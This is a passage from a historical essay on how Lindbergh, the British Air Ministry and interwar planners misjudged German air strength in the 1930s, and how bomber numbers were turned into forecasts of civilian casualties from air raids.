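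Lindbergh's own best-known figure comes from his journal for 9 September 1938, excerpted in American Heritage's *The Wartime Journals of Charles A. Lindbergh*. After dining near Paris with Guy La Chambre, the French air minister, he wrote that Germany was building 500 to 800 warplanes a month, "according to the best estimates". He put French output at 45 to 50 and British at about 70. France hoped to have 2,600 first-line aircraft by April 1940, and he thought Germany was probably building that many every three or four months. He concluded that the German air fleet was stronger than those of all other European countries combined.

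German factories actually built about 280 combat aircraft a month in 1938. Lindbergh's range was nearly two to nearly three times that number. Even with trainers and transports included, output averaged about 436 a month, still below his range. At 280 combat aircraft a month, Germany needed more than nine months to build 2,600 warplanes.

It isn't clear that Germans gave him this figure. "The best estimates" could have been American, French or British, and he wrote the entry after an evening with a French minister whose own air force was in a desperate state. According to HistoryNet, the American ambassador in Paris, William Bullitt, had also told him that France did not have enough modern aircraft even to "put up a show in case of war". German tours had shaped his view of German aircraft, but his despair about France also came from French and American sources.

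The tours were better evidence of the quality of German aircraft than of their numbers. A pilot of Lindbergh's ability could fly a Bf 109 and judge its handling, controls and general quality, and the Germans could not easily have deceived him about these. But a test flight could not show him how many Bf 109s left the factories each month. Even a factory visit would have shown him more about floor space and machinery than about deliveries, spare parts or trained crews. His expertise gave weight to everything he said, including the production figures, which he was not specially qualified to judge.

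On 21 September 1938 Lindbergh had lunch in London with Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador to Britain, and then gave him a written report. In the passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes, he stated that the German air fleet was without doubt stronger than any other country's, and that Germany's military strength gave it the power "either to preserve or destroy" European civilisation. The US State Department later printed his comparison of the European air forces in its diplomatic papers for 1938.

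Lindbergh's last main tour came after Munich, so it could not have affected the conference. At a dinner in the American embassy in Berlin on 18 October, Göring handed Lindbergh the German Eagle medal on Hitler's orders. According to Smith's papers, neither Smith nor Lindbergh had known of it in advance. Göring then talked about the new Junkers Ju 88 bomber. He said it flew at 500 kilometres an hour, and that this was a real speed, not "a magazine figure". He expected to have an aircraft capable of 800 soon.

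Three days later, at the Rechlin test centre, the Germans showed Lindbergh the Ju 88 and let him fly a Bf 109 for half an hour. They asked him and the American air attaché, Major Arthur Vanaman, not to mention having seen the bomber. Göring's figure matches the prototype's speed before redesign as a dive-bomber reduced it to 300. He may have been quoting honestly from an early test. Göring knew so little about aircraft that he may not have understood how misleading the number was.

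### Whether Chamberlain relied on the September report

Lindbergh's assessment of German air power is unlikely to have had much influence on the Munich agreement, although writers on German deception sometimes link the two directly. London and Paris had agreed on the transfer of the Sudetenland before 21 September, the day the Czechoslovak government accepted it and Lindbergh had lunch with Kennedy. Chamberlain left for Godesberg the next day. A report written at that point could not have persuaded him to give up the territory. At most, it could have influenced how he responded to Hitler's harsher terms in the following week.

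Lindbergh also recorded in his journal a lunch at which Kennedy told him that Chamberlain realised how disastrous a war with Germany would be at that time and was making every effort to avoid one. Chamberlain had therefore settled on this view before Lindbergh's own report could have added to his fears.

There is better evidence that Lindbergh's views reached other British ministers. In February 1939 Lord Lothian, a Liberal peer, told an audience in Toronto that Lindbergh had reported on German strength and Russian weakness in the air to Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, according to Papers Past's *Power in the Air*. Lothian said Lindbergh did this shortly before the Czech crisis, on the advice of Lady Astor, a Conservative MP with many political friends. Inskip sat in the Cabinet, so he could plausibly have passed the information to Chamberlain, though Lothian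 did not say what Inskip did with it.

A columnist in The Spectator (1939) recalled introducing Lindbergh to two Cabinet ministers after Lindbergh asked how he could help Britain. The columnist wrote that "little came of his suggestion" and that Lindbergh saw the German aircraft only afterwards. The two stories may overlap or describe separate meetings. Contemporaries did suspect that Lindbergh had some influence. Ellen Wilkinson, a Labour MP, alluded to his activities in the October 1938 Commons debate on the crisis, according to *Lindbergh Impressed* (Papers Past).

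Senior British officials feared German bombing well before Lindbergh's report. In May 1938 Sir Warren Fisher, the head of the civil service, told Kennedy over lunch that Germany was building an air force "designed to demolish London completely in one fell swoop", and that German plans assumed a war with Britain would be over within 30 days. Kennedy cabled this to Washington in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*. Germany had no such force in 1938. Lindbergh's report probably gave an expert's support to a belief that British officials already held.

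### The case for Smith and Lindbergh

In 1940, after Germany defeated France, critics in the United States accused both men of exaggerating German air strength to discourage Americans from resisting Hitler. The Hoover Institution revived the argument in 1984 when it published Smith's papers. Shearer calls the accusations illogical and purely political, and an article on HistoryNet describes Smith's assessments of the Luftwaffe as "largely accurate".

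There is fairly strong evidence that Smith and Lindbergh did not exaggerate deliberately. In November 1936 Smith travelled to Washington at his own expense to convince his superiors that Germany was a serious threat. Marshall and Baruch used his work to argue for American rearmament, the opposite of what a German agent of influence would have wanted. Lindbergh presumably believed his inflated production figure, since he wrote it in a private journal, where he had nobody to deceive.

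Both men also gave the United States information it badly needed. Major General H. H. Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Corps, praised Lindbergh for information on the "size and strength" of the Luftwaffe. Lindbergh probably deserved the praise more for his reports on aircraft types, factories and technical progress than for his numbers. The Bf 109 and He 111 were good aircraft, and an American officer who dismissed the whole force as a sham would have made a worse mistake than Lindbergh did.

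The defence is less convincing on how Lindbergh used his estimates. In the journal entry of 9 September he called a French attack on Germany over Czechoslovakia "suicide". That was advice about whether to go to war, and it rested partly on production figures that were far too high. It also left out what the Luftwaffe lacked, such as trained crews, spare engines and the range to bomb London effectively from Germany. He could not have learned about most of these on a guided tour. Even honest reports from him could therefore help the German bluff almost as much as lies.

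### Planned deception and ordinary showing off

Whaley divided German rearmament into three periods, each with its own aims and methods of deception: evasion of arms control from 1919 to 1926, covert rearmament from 1927 to 1935, and rearmament combined with bluff from 1935 to 1939. His scheme captures the change in what Hitler wanted foreigners to believe. But it can also lead readers to see every air display after 1935 as part of a plan, even though air forces everywhere flew their best aircraft at shows and kept visitors away from the worst ones.

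In the strict sense, a display was deceptive only if the Germans knew it would create a false impression and arranged it for that reason. The repainted transports and the invented designation for Udet's record aircraft meet this definition. The Zurich Do 17 is a doubtful case, since a manufacturer had its own commercial reasons to enter a specially built machine. Lindbergh's tours fit the definition poorly because an American attaché proposed them and the aircraft were what they appeared to be, although the hosts were happy for him to draw large conclusions from a small selection.

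Hitler's claim of air parity was probably a planned deception. He had a motive to overstate and gave no details that anyone could check. But he may have believed some of what he told Simon, because Göring wanted impressive numbers partly to impress him.

The exaggeration also looks less organised than the earlier concealment. A liaison commission in the Defence Ministry had worked to obstruct Allied inspectors in Germany, and from 1934 a central bureau co-ordinated covert rearmament. The Air Ministry seems to have been unprepared for Hitler's announcement in 1935 and to have improvised displays to match what he had already claimed.

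Some of the largest exaggerations did not come from Germany at all. After Munich, Göring's own newspaper in Essen stated that Germany had possessed 3,000 front-line aircraft at the time of the conference, leaving out reserves and trainers. Papers Past's *Hitler's War Fleet* reproduces an American correspondent's account of it. That was almost exactly right. American figures from the same months were much further from the German records:

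| Claim | Who made it | German records |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 front-line aircraft at the time of Munich | Göring's newspaper | 2,999 without transports |
| 500 to 800 warplanes a month, September 1938 | Lindbergh, in his journal | About 280 a month in 1938 |
| 10,000 first-line fighters and bombers, January 1939 | Lindbergh, as officials in Washington described his advice | About 1,900 in late September 1938, without dive-bombers |
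| 1,000 aircraft a month, January 1939 | Kennedy and Bullitt | About 690 a month of all types in 1939 |

The third figure comes from the Otago Daily Times' *German Warplanes* (1939), which reported what State Department officials said Lindbergh had told them. Someone who relayed it may have confused first-line aircraft with all aircraft. The fourth is also indirect, since Papers Past's *Chaos in Europe* reports what members of a congressional committee told journalists after hearing the two ambassadors in private. Both figures still show how large the Luftwaffe was said to be in American discussion three months after Munich.

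Göring's newspaper described the Luftwaffe's strength at the time accurately, but its promise of 6,000 front-line aircraft by 1940 was misleading. Eleven months after Munich the Luftwaffe had 3,609 aircraft, excluding transports. This was an increase of about 20 per cent, far too slow to double the force by 1940. When German figures appeared in the press in late October 1938, the Daily Telegraph's Berlin correspondent read them as a warning to Britain and France that all efforts to catch up would be useless, according to the Nelson Evening Mail.

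Foreigners had little reliable information to correct such claims. *The German Air Force*, an independent estimate written after the Munich agreement, noted that Germany treated sending information about its air force to other countries as a form of high treason. It said that no subject attracted wilder misstatements, and that talk of German superiority in the air had helped shape opinion at the time of the agreement.

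## British estimates of German air strength, 1934 to 1938

Between the wars, just under forty officers in the British Air Ministry collected intelligence on all the world's air forces. Between a third and a half of them had come back from retirement, as the historian Sebastian Cox explains in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Air Intelligence* (1997). One small sub-section handled all intelligence on Germany, including the location of Luftwaffe units, factory output and possible targets for British bombers. It sent its findings to the Air Staff, the senior officers who planned for the RAF and estimated the strength of foreign air forces.

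Most of the sub-section's material came through diplomatic channels: attachés' visits, official announcements, published literature, and reports from the Secret Intelligence Service and friendly foreign services. From 1935 British listening stations also picked up wireless traffic from the Luftwaffe's heavier aircraft, but not from the fighters' short-range radios. Analysts used the patterns in this traffic to work out how the long-range units were organised. Nobody was photographing Germany systematically from the air, and the Air Ministry had no fully developed technical section, so it was better placed to count German bombers than to judge how far they could carry a load.

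The Foreign Office controlled the Secret Intelligence Service, and Sir Robert Vansittart, the Foreign Office's permanent head, built up a private network in Germany. *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1967), a McGill University thesis, quotes Vansittart's recollection that an informant inside the German Air Ministry gave him the ministry's budget and details of aircraft construction. Group Captain Malcolm Christie, a former British air attaché in Berlin, also supplied the Foreign Office with information about the Luftwaffe.

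A separate body, the Industrial Intelligence Centre, studied the German economy. All these offices sent their reports to the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the army, navy and air force, who jointly advised the Cabinet on war. According to the historian Wesley Wark's *British Military and Economic Intelligence* (1984), they spent most of the decade collecting details without trying to synthesise them. A joint intelligence committee, set up in July 1936 to co-ordinate the work, remained marginal until the summer of 1939.

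Before 1935, some Germans hardly bothered to hide the new air force. In June 1933 an official of the German Air Ministry told the British air attaché, Group Captain Herring, that trying to keep air rearmament secret was useless. The official later took this back, and Herring suspected that Berlin had arranged the conversation to test British reactions. Purves relates that when Herring once pointed out two new express mail planes to the wife of a German aviation official, she replied, "Oh, those will be two of the new single-seater fighters, I suppose."

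### Baldwin and Churchill in 1934

A Foreign Office memorandum of February 1934 put the number of German military aircraft at 338, including 62 still under construction. The Air Ministry thought German factories were producing about 60 complete aircraft a month. The production figures on HyperWar show that Germany built 368 aircraft in 1933, none of them classed as combat types, and an average of 164 a month in 1934. The two countries may have classified aircraft differently, but British officials seem to have overestimated the number of German warplanes and underestimated how quickly the factories were expanding.

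The Air Ministry's forecasts were also low. In June 1934 the Air Staff expected Germany to have 480 first-line aircraft by the autumn of 1935 and 1,440 by 1942. Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, wrote that he shared "the prevalent scepticism" about Air Ministry estimates. That autumn the ministry revised its forecast to 1,300 first-line aircraft by the autumn of 1936 and eventually 1,500 to 1,600. Sir Edward Ellington, the chief of the Air Staff, personally believed that Germany could build up rapidly to 2,000. According to Purves, his opinion did not go to the Cabinet because it seemed "unduly alarming".

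The argument became public in the Commons on 28 November 1934. Winston Churchill, then a Conservative backbencher, had sent Baldwin his main points in advance, and he told members to assume that anything Baldwin did not contradict was true. Churchill said that Germany's illegal air force was rapidly approaching equality with Britain's (Hansard, 1934). If neither side changed its plans, he said, the German force would be at least as strong as the British in a year, nearly 50 per cent stronger by the end of 1936 and nearly twice as strong in 1937. He also said Germany had 200 to 300 fast civil aircraft that it could convert into bombers within hours.

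Baldwin replied that Germany had between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft and that most accounts in the press were "very much exaggerated". The French government's figure was 1,100. He stressed that these figures were totals, whereas Britain's 880 aircraft were first-line machines, backed by a far larger number of others. He said that Germany's real strength was less than half Britain's strength in Europe, and that if Germany did not speed up its programme, Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50 per cent in a year.

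For this comparison, the Air Ministry had started with 1,000 aircraft, the top of the range, and subtracted reserves on the British scale. That left about 250 aircraft in German first-line units, against at least 560 British aircraft for home defence. German records show that Baldwin's account of the situation at the time was sound. The secret air force had 584 aircraft of operational types in December 1934, according to the official RAF history reproduced in ibiblio's *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*.

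Few of these were in working squadrons. Purves reports that Germany had formed 22 of its 48 planned squadrons, at least on paper, with an average of six or seven aircraft each, or about 150 in all. He dates these figures, and a total of 565 military aircraft, to the end of 1935. But German factories built 1,823 combat aircraft in 1935 alone, so the figures almost certainly describe the end of 1934.

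Churchill was wrong about the strength of the German air force in 1934, but he judged the trend better. Collier's table of establishments, which leaves out German transports, gives Germany a lead of about 1.7 to 1 at the end of September 1938. Churchill had expected a lead of nearly two to one in 1937, which was too early. But he had assumed that Britain would keep to its existing programme, and Britain expanded faster.

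### Baldwin's admission in May 1935

Hitler's claim of air parity in March 1935 divided the British government. The Air Staff maintained that the RAF was still considerably stronger, while the Cabinet preferred to believe Hitler. The official history supports the Air Staff. It estimates that Germany had at most 1,000 operational aircraft that March, while Britain, with reserves, had at least 3,000. The Cabinet did have other grounds for concern, because new evidence showed that German production was growing faster than the government had expected.

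On 22 May Baldwin told the Commons that he still had no reason to doubt his November figure for existing German aircraft, but that he had been "completely wrong" about the future. He said that neither he nor his advisers had known how fast German production was accelerating, and that the only facts he could offer were "those which I have from Herr Hitler himself".

The official history describes this confession as inaccurate and unnecessary, because Baldwin had made his forecast conditional on Germany not accelerating its programme, and Germany had accelerated it. This defence is too generous. As Purves points out, Baldwin's forecast rested on a German first line of about 500 in November 1935 and seems to have ignored the Air Ministry's revised estimate of 1,300 by October 1936. His own experts had thus expected the German force to more than double within a year, but he told the House that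 Churchill's figures for 1937 were considerably exaggerated.

Hitler also influenced Britain's next forecast, but in the opposite direction. In the March talks he had said he aimed for parity with France. In May he declared publicly that Germany would limit its air force to parity with the other individual western powers. Hansard records that Baldwin told the Commons this confirmed the basis of Britain's air plans. British planners put France's first line at about 1,500 aircraft, so they expected Germany to have 1,500 by March 1937 and planned a home force of 1,512 to match.

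The Air Staff had wanted until March 1939 to reach 1,500 aircraft. They thought the Germans might have that many by 1937 but would need two more years to make the force ready for war. They also discounted Göring's claim that Germany would have 2,000 aircraft by the end of 1935. Churchill repeatedly attacked the figure of 1,500 as too low. Hitler had exaggerated his current strength and understated his ambitions in the same conversations, and the understatement helped to keep British forecasts low.

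### The estimates of 1937 and 1938

In later estimates the Air Ministry paid more attention to what German bombers could do to Britain. Air Ministry intelligence believed Germany had 800 bombers that could technically reach Britain from German soil, according to an account on the history site Weapons and Warfare that seems to refer to 1937. By September it had identified 738 in units and thought 500 to 600 were serviceable.

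The count was plausible, since the Luftwaffe had 1,128 bombers a year later. The ministry probably overestimated how many were fit to fly. It assumed that 68 to 81 per cent of the identified bombers were, well above the true rate in August 1938 but below the rate the Luftwaffe briefly reached that September. It also relied too heavily on the word "technically", since German commanders thought they needed bases in the Low Countries first.

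In September 1938, air intelligence officers questioned the official worst case, in which Germany could drop 945 tons of bombs on Britain in 24 hours. Planners had calculated this figure by assuming that Germany would use its whole long-range force against Britain and that every Heinkel He 111 could arrive with a full load. In a paper that Grimwood discusses, the intelligence officers said that such a concentration of force was impractical from the existing airfields and highly improbable while Germany was fighting Czechoslovakia and France. According to their information, most of the Luftwaffe's bombers were facing Czechoslovakia. Grimwood thinks this information probably came from Christie or from Paul Thümmel, an officer in German military intelligence who had been passing secrets to the Czechs since 1937.

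The paper suggested halving the figure to about 470 tons, a reduction admittedly made "without analysis". Even that may have been high, since the He 111s based closest to Britain could have carried about 270 tons with half loads, though some Do 17s might have added to this. The original worst-case figure was three and a half times the He 111s' 270 tons.

The paper did not reach the Cabinet. On 10 September the chief of the Air Staff, Sir Cyril Newall, told the air minister, Sir Kingsley Wood, that he could not imagine Germany attacking as a "bolt from the blue". Wark concludes, and Grimwood agrees, that one such message could not overturn ideas that airmen and civilians had been repeating for twenty years.

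### How large the errors were

The errors for the middle years are hard to measure because there is no known return of German air strength between December 1934 and August 1938. The table's figures for 1935 to 1937 are rough estimates that assume steady growth from 584 aircraft to 2,847. They are probably too high, especially for 1935, because the starting figure of 584 includes aircraft outside the squadrons. The real forecasting errors for those years may have been smaller.

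| Date | British figure | German strength | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1934 | 600 to 1,000 military aircraft (Baldwin) | 584 in December | 3 to 71% too high |
| November 1935 | About 500 first-line (1934 forecast) | About 1,160, interpolated | About 57% too low |
| October 1936 | 1,300 first-line (autumn 1934 forecast) | About 1,740, interpolated | About 25% too low |
| March 1937 | 1,500 first-line (1935 forecast) | About 2,000, interpolated | About 25% too low |
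| August 1938 | 1,500 to 1,600 first-line (1934 forecast of eventual strength) | 2,847 | 44 to 47% too low |

The Air Staff slightly overestimated the German air force when it was tiny and then failed to foresee how far it would grow. By 1938 Air Staff planners were exaggerating the weight of bombs Germany could drop on Britain.

The size of the errors also depends on which German aircraft a historian counts. Martin Gilbert's high figure for September 1939 makes the British forecasts look far too low and Churchill's warnings look right. Overy's correction counts only serviceable combat aircraft. The same rule gives Germany about 1,620 aircraft in August 1938 (57 per cent of 2,847), almost exactly the eventual strength that the Air Ministry had forecast in 1934.

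That match was luck, because the Air Ministry had not predicted a force of nearly 3,000 aircraft with no reserves and many machines under repair. It used "first-line strength" to mean aircraft organised in squadrons and backed by at least twice as many in reserve. Overy's correction still matters because, if Gilbert's figures were right, Britain never overestimated German air strength by enough to need explaining.

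### Why the estimates went wrong

According to Wark, the Air Staff first underestimated the Luftwaffe and later overestimated it. The low forecasts of 1934 and 1935 and the worst case of 1938 fit this sequence. *The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark 2010), his book on British intelligence and Nazi Germany, treats such faulty assessments as crucial in shaping appeasement. British airmen's assumptions help explain both errors.

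One British assumption was that the Germans were efficient. British officers believed that a competent air force would expand at a measured pace, train its crews thoroughly and build reserves before adding squadrons. The Air Staff opposed a very rapid expansion of the RAF because they thought it would ruin the service's quality, and they expected German officers to reason the same way. They did not foresee that Göring would put nearly everything into the front line. This belief kept the early forecasts low. Once Germany had the aircraft, the same belief could make the Luftwaffe look stronger than it was, because a British officer who saw a large front line would assume that it also had spare engines and trained crews in reserve.

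Politicians made a cruder mistake by treating the number of aircraft as a measure of fighting power. Baldwin warned against this in November 1934, when he told the Commons that a mechanic needed about three years' training and that a pilot needed a year to learn military flying and longer to learn night flying, navigation and gunnery. But his own government's expansion scheme of July 1934 had put aircraft numbers first, setting aside only £1.2 million over five years for reserves. According to ibiblio, the planners cared more about impressing Germany than about getting the RAF ready to fight soon. Ministers hoped that announcing the scheme would deter Germany, but Germany accelerated its own programme.

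The most damaging mistake was to treat what German bombers might be able to do as evidence of what Germany planned to do. Grimwood finds that the Air Staff and the Cabinet wrongly believed Germany was building a strategic bombing force with London high among its targets. The RAF's leaders saw strategic bombing as the reason their service existed, so they could easily suppose that the Luftwaffe's leaders did too.

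In May 1938 Kennedy cabled Washington Sir Warren Fisher's remark that Germany was building an air force to demolish London. The remark reflected the same mistake. The Luftwaffe's bombers were meant mainly for fighting Germany's neighbours on the continent, and its staff had named their first British targets only that February.

Sir John Slessor, the Air Ministry's director of plans during the crisis, later defended the pessimists. He admitted that military staffs tend to assume the worst, but argued that the Air Staff would have deserved blame if they had given no warning and Germany had turned its whole air force on Britain. That was a good reason to report the worst case, but ministers also needed to know how unlikely it was. The Cabinet did not hear from the officers who had begun to work that out.

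Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian known for her study of the Pearl Harbor attack, attributed the low early estimates to self-deception. A government has reasons to prefer a reassuring figure if it does not want to pay for rearmament or admit that a treaty has failed. The treatment of Ellington's opinion and Baldwin's silence about the forecast of 1,300 support her explanation.

But Wohlstetter's explanation, self-deception, does not account for the estimates of existing strength, which were too high in 1934, when low ones would have been more comfortable. It also fits the way ministers used the estimates better than the way the Air Staff produced them. The Air Staff had professional reasons for expecting slow growth, and the Foreign Office openly challenged its forecasts.

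### How much of the error was Germany's doing

Germany's clearest success was Hitler's claim of parity, which the Cabinet believed against the advice of its own airmen. But the claim led Britain to rearm faster, because frightened ministers pressed for a quicker expansion than the Air Staff wanted. Erhard Milch exaggerated the Luftwaffe's strength several times during the decade, according to Grimwood, but he and others also played down Hitler's claim.

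German secrecy probably did more than German boasting to distort British estimates. Baldwin called Germany "a dark continent" in the November 1934 debate and blamed much of Europe's apprehension on ignorance of what was happening there. Officials who did not know how many crews the Luftwaffe had trained had to guess, and their fears and assumptions influenced their guesses.

Some of the most exaggerated figures appeared in Britain before Germany had begun its bluff. In November 1933, sixteen months before Hitler's parity claim, the *Daily Mail* reported that Germany could create a fleet of 10,000 or more aircraft in eighteen months. Lord Rothermere's newspapers, including the *Mail*, also repeated a French estimate that German factories on a war footing could soon build 2,500 aircraft a month. Purves traces that number to German output in the First World War, when aircraft were much simpler.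 Germany was building about 700 a month when war broke out in 1939.

Estimates of how many civil aircraft Germany could turn into warplanes varied just as widely. The Air Ministry estimated about 250 in early 1934. Captain Guest, a member of parliament, put the number at 1,099 in March and 1,800 in July. The Rothermere newspapers went as high as 2,400, which exceeded the Air Ministry's figure for the entire licensed German civil fleet. *The Production of Military Aeroplanes* (1939), an article in an engineering journal, still described estimates of German air power as ranging from very cautious to ridiculous, "usually according to the temperament of the forecaster".

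High estimates were politically useful to critics of the government, some of whom got their information from officials. Ralph Wigram of the Foreign Office briefed journalists on the more disturbing reports and was among Churchill's most valuable sources. Vansittart said he told Churchill whatever he knew, and he leaked Hitler's parity claim to the newspapers without the government's permission. Both men wanted faster rearmament. They may have believed everything they passed on, but the public was more likely to hear alarming reports than reassuring ones.

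The armed services also had a financial reason to stress the danger from the air, though it is harder to show that this changed anyone's estimate. When Neville Chamberlain, as chancellor, cut the 1934 defence programme from £76 million to £50 million, he increased the home air force's share and halved the extra money for the army. The Air Ministry clearly gained from the fear of bombing. But in 1934 and 1935 its own forecasts were lower than those of its critics, and it asked for more time to expand, whereas a desire for funds would have encouraged higher forecasts and faster expansion.

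Purves concludes that government estimates, particularly of the Luftwaffe, were usually closer to the truth than those from the press or private members of parliament. He attributes much of the difference to what each group counted. The press and private members counted factories, airfields, flying clubs and mail planes, which might one day contribute to an air force, while the Air Ministry counted squadrons that could fight.

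His finding is convincing for the number of aircraft in 1934 but weaker for the years just before Munich, because he wrote in 1966, when most of the government's records were still closed and the published diplomatic documents had a gap from June 1934 to February 1938. He also judged the British press by *The Times*, the *Manchester Guardian* and the *Observer*. He thinks the exaggerated public estimates had some value, since they countered pacifist opposition to a larger RAF and disturbed the Air Ministry's complacency.

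Germany was therefore only partly responsible for the British errors. Hitler's claims affected ministers in 1935, and German secrecy made every later estimate harder to check. But the belief that mattered most in 1938, that the Luftwaffe was ready to devastate London, owed more to British ideas about air war than to any figure Germany supplied. According to the Wanganui Chronicle, even the figure of 3,000 aircraft at the time of Munich, which Göring's newspaper printed with approval that October, was an Italian estimate.

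## How aircraft numbers became forecasts of mass death

To turn the number of German bombers into an estimate of deaths in London, British planners relied on two assumptions. The first was that the war would begin with a "knock-out blow", a bombing attack meant to force surrender within days or weeks. The second, based on casualties in the First World War, was that every ton of bombs would kill or injure fifty people.

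### From the London raids to Baldwin's speech

Both ideas came from small raids. During the First World War, the Germans dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain, killing 1,413 people and injuring some 3,400. About 128 aircraft reached London in eighteen aeroplane raids in 1917 and 1918. Richard Titmuss gives these figures in *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), his official history of Britain's wartime social services.

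Officials were more struck by how Londoners had behaved. In the winter of 1917–18 more than 100,000 people sheltered in the underground night after night, and one night in February the number reached 300,000. They were sheltering from perhaps half a dozen slow aircraft. They may have been frightened, but they were also behaving sensibly. But in 1924 the first government committee on air raid precautions concluded, partly from reports of these crowds, that the effect of bombing on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical damage. Titmuss went through thousands of official papers from the interwar years and reports in his chapter *The Expected Consequences* that he found hardly a hint of any basis for this fear beyond instinct.

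In 1933 Knauss drew on Giulio Douhet, who had turned the same expectation into a general theory. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), Douhet argued that no defence could stop bombers and that the side that hit the other's cities first and hardest would win, because the civilians under attack would make their government ask for peace.

British officials reached much the same view with little help from Douhet, whose book had no English edition until the 1940s. In 1922 Lord Balfour, then presiding over the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war on the Cabinet's behalf, warned that a continental enemy could drop 75 tons of bombs a day on London indefinitely. The worst German raid of the First World War had dropped three tons. Balfour must have been thinking mainly of France, since Germany had no air force.

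Stanley Baldwin, who led the largest party in the governing coalition, gave the idea its best-known form on 10 November 1932, when he closed a Commons debate on disarmament. He said that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from being bombed, and that "the bomber will always get through" (Hansard). To defend one town, he said, fighters would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, perhaps full of cloud. The argument was reasonable in 1932, before radar. Baldwin concluded that the only defence was to attack, which meant having to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

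Baldwin was arguing that all air forces should be abolished, if possible. Because airliners could be turned into bombers, he wanted the countries that had air forces, together with Germany, to look for a way to control civil aviation too. He had no faith in treaties that only banned the bombing of civilians, because he thought a desperate country would break them. On his air power site, Airminded (2007), the historian Brett Holman finds a slender hope in the speech, where most writers have seen only despair. Holman also asks why a government in which Baldwin had so much power did not do more for such proposals at the disarmament conference then meeting in Geneva.

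Politicians soon used the phrase for other purposes. For *It's that quote again — II* (2019), Holman searched British newspapers for the phrase and found few uses before July 1934, when the government proposed to expand the Royal Air Force. Lord Ponsonby, who led the Labour peers, quoted it to argue that a bigger air force would be no defence. Baldwin agreed that some bombers would always get through, but replied that a strong force could make an attacker doubt whether the attempt was worth it.

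### The planners' arithmetic

Civil servants needed numbers, because somebody had to decide how many hospital beds and ambulances to provide. They got them from a simple product:

casualties = tons of bombs per day × number of days × casualties per ton

The Air Staff's estimates of the daily tonnage rose steeply once Germany began to rearm. The last column below applies the rate of fifty per ton.

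| Date of estimate | Tons per day | Casualties per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 100 on the first day, falling to 50 | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
| June 1934 | 150 | 7,500 |
| January 1937 | 644 | 32,200 |
| March 1939 | 700 | 35,000 |

The Air Staff based its 1937 estimate of bomb tonnage on a forecast of German aircraft numbers. It expected Germany to have 2,520 first-line aircraft by April 1939, including 1,710 bombers. If every bomber flew, they could drop 2,250 tons a day, or about 1.3 tons each. The Air Staff subtracted a third for bombers that Germany would send against France, which left 1,500 tons. It then made deductions for British defences, bad weather, forced landings and other losses, and arrived at 644 tons a day.

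The planners did not assume the maximum for every figure, but they allowed for an opening attack of up to 3,500 tons of bombs in the first 24 hours, partly because they thought Germans loved anything colossal. At fifty casualties a ton, a third of them fatal, that one day would have killed about 58,000 people. German attacks killed about 60,600 civilians in the United Kingdom during the whole of the Second World War.

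The most widely repeated forecast comes from a paper on compensation for civilians, which Titmuss's *References to Unpublished Sources* dates to 1 June 1937. It assumed that sixty days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. Writers usually explain the total as 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days at 50 casualties a ton (600 × 60 × 50 = 1,800,000). Titmuss gives the casualty totals and the sixty days, and the 600 tons follows from them if each ton causes 50 casualties. The Air Staff's own figure of 644 tons a day would have produced 1.93 million casualties, so it was probably rounded down to 600.

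Other departments used the same multiplier in their own calculations. The Ministry of Health calculated in 1938–39 that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime, because coffins would have taken 20 million square feet of timber a month. The Ministry of Health was in no position to challenge the Air Staff about bombing, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of fifty had come from.

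### Sixteen night raids

The Air Staff based its estimate of casualties per ton of bombs on sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18. It counted 1,088 casualties, 270 killed and 818 injured, and estimated that the raiders had dropped 21 tons. That made 52 casualties a ton, which the Air Staff rounded to fifty.

Titmuss disputes the figure in a footnote. The official history of the air war later put the tonnage at about 24.5, which lowers the rate to about 45 casualties per ton. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for a shelter in the East End another 28. Excluding those and using the higher tonnage gives a rate of about 38. Two raids, involving seventeen aircraft in total, accounted for more than 40 per cent of the casualties. A single disaster, at Odhams printing works in Long Acre during the raid of 28 January 1918, accounted for 123. *Air-raid casualties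 in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) describes that raid through an officer's memories. The Air Staff also assumed that a third of casualties would die, but in these raids a quarter did.

In its defence, the Air Staff could have chosen a far more alarming number. The two daylight raids on London had caused 121 casualties per ton of bombs, and the Air Staff expected most future attacks to come by day. But the rate for the whole country during the war was only 16.

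Applying any fixed rate to sixty days of bombing was a worse mistake than choosing fifty casualties per ton. As people died, went to hospital or left London, each further ton of bombs would have caused fewer casualties because fewer people remained in the areas hit. The planners expected millions to flee the city, yet they used the same rate for all sixty days.

### How officials read the war in Spain

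On 26 April 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, German and Italian aircraft fighting for Franco destroyed most of the Basque town of Guernica in an afternoon. The Basque government reported 1,654 dead, and many people abroad took the raid as a preview of what would happen to their own cities. Later historians have mostly put the deaths far lower, often between 150 and 300.

Even the true figure from Guernica would have been a poor guide to how many people bombing would kill in London. Guernica was a small town with no fighters or anti-aircraft guns to defend it, and the bombers came from bases close by. The raid strengthened the Luftwaffe's reputation more than any flypast did, but it can hardly count as part of a deliberate bluff, because Germany denied responsibility and Franco's side blamed the fires on retreating Basque troops.

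British officials made more use of Barcelona. In March 1938 a series of raids there reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, 1,000 of them deaths, with 42 tons of bombs. The Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department used these figures to set a new rate of 72 casualties a ton, and arbitrarily assumed that half the injured were badly hurt and half slightly. About six months later it received figures for almost the whole war, which showed that 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona and caused 17.2 casualties a ton. Those totals imply a rate of only about 14 for all the other raids, so officials had based their formula on a few exceptionally deadly days.

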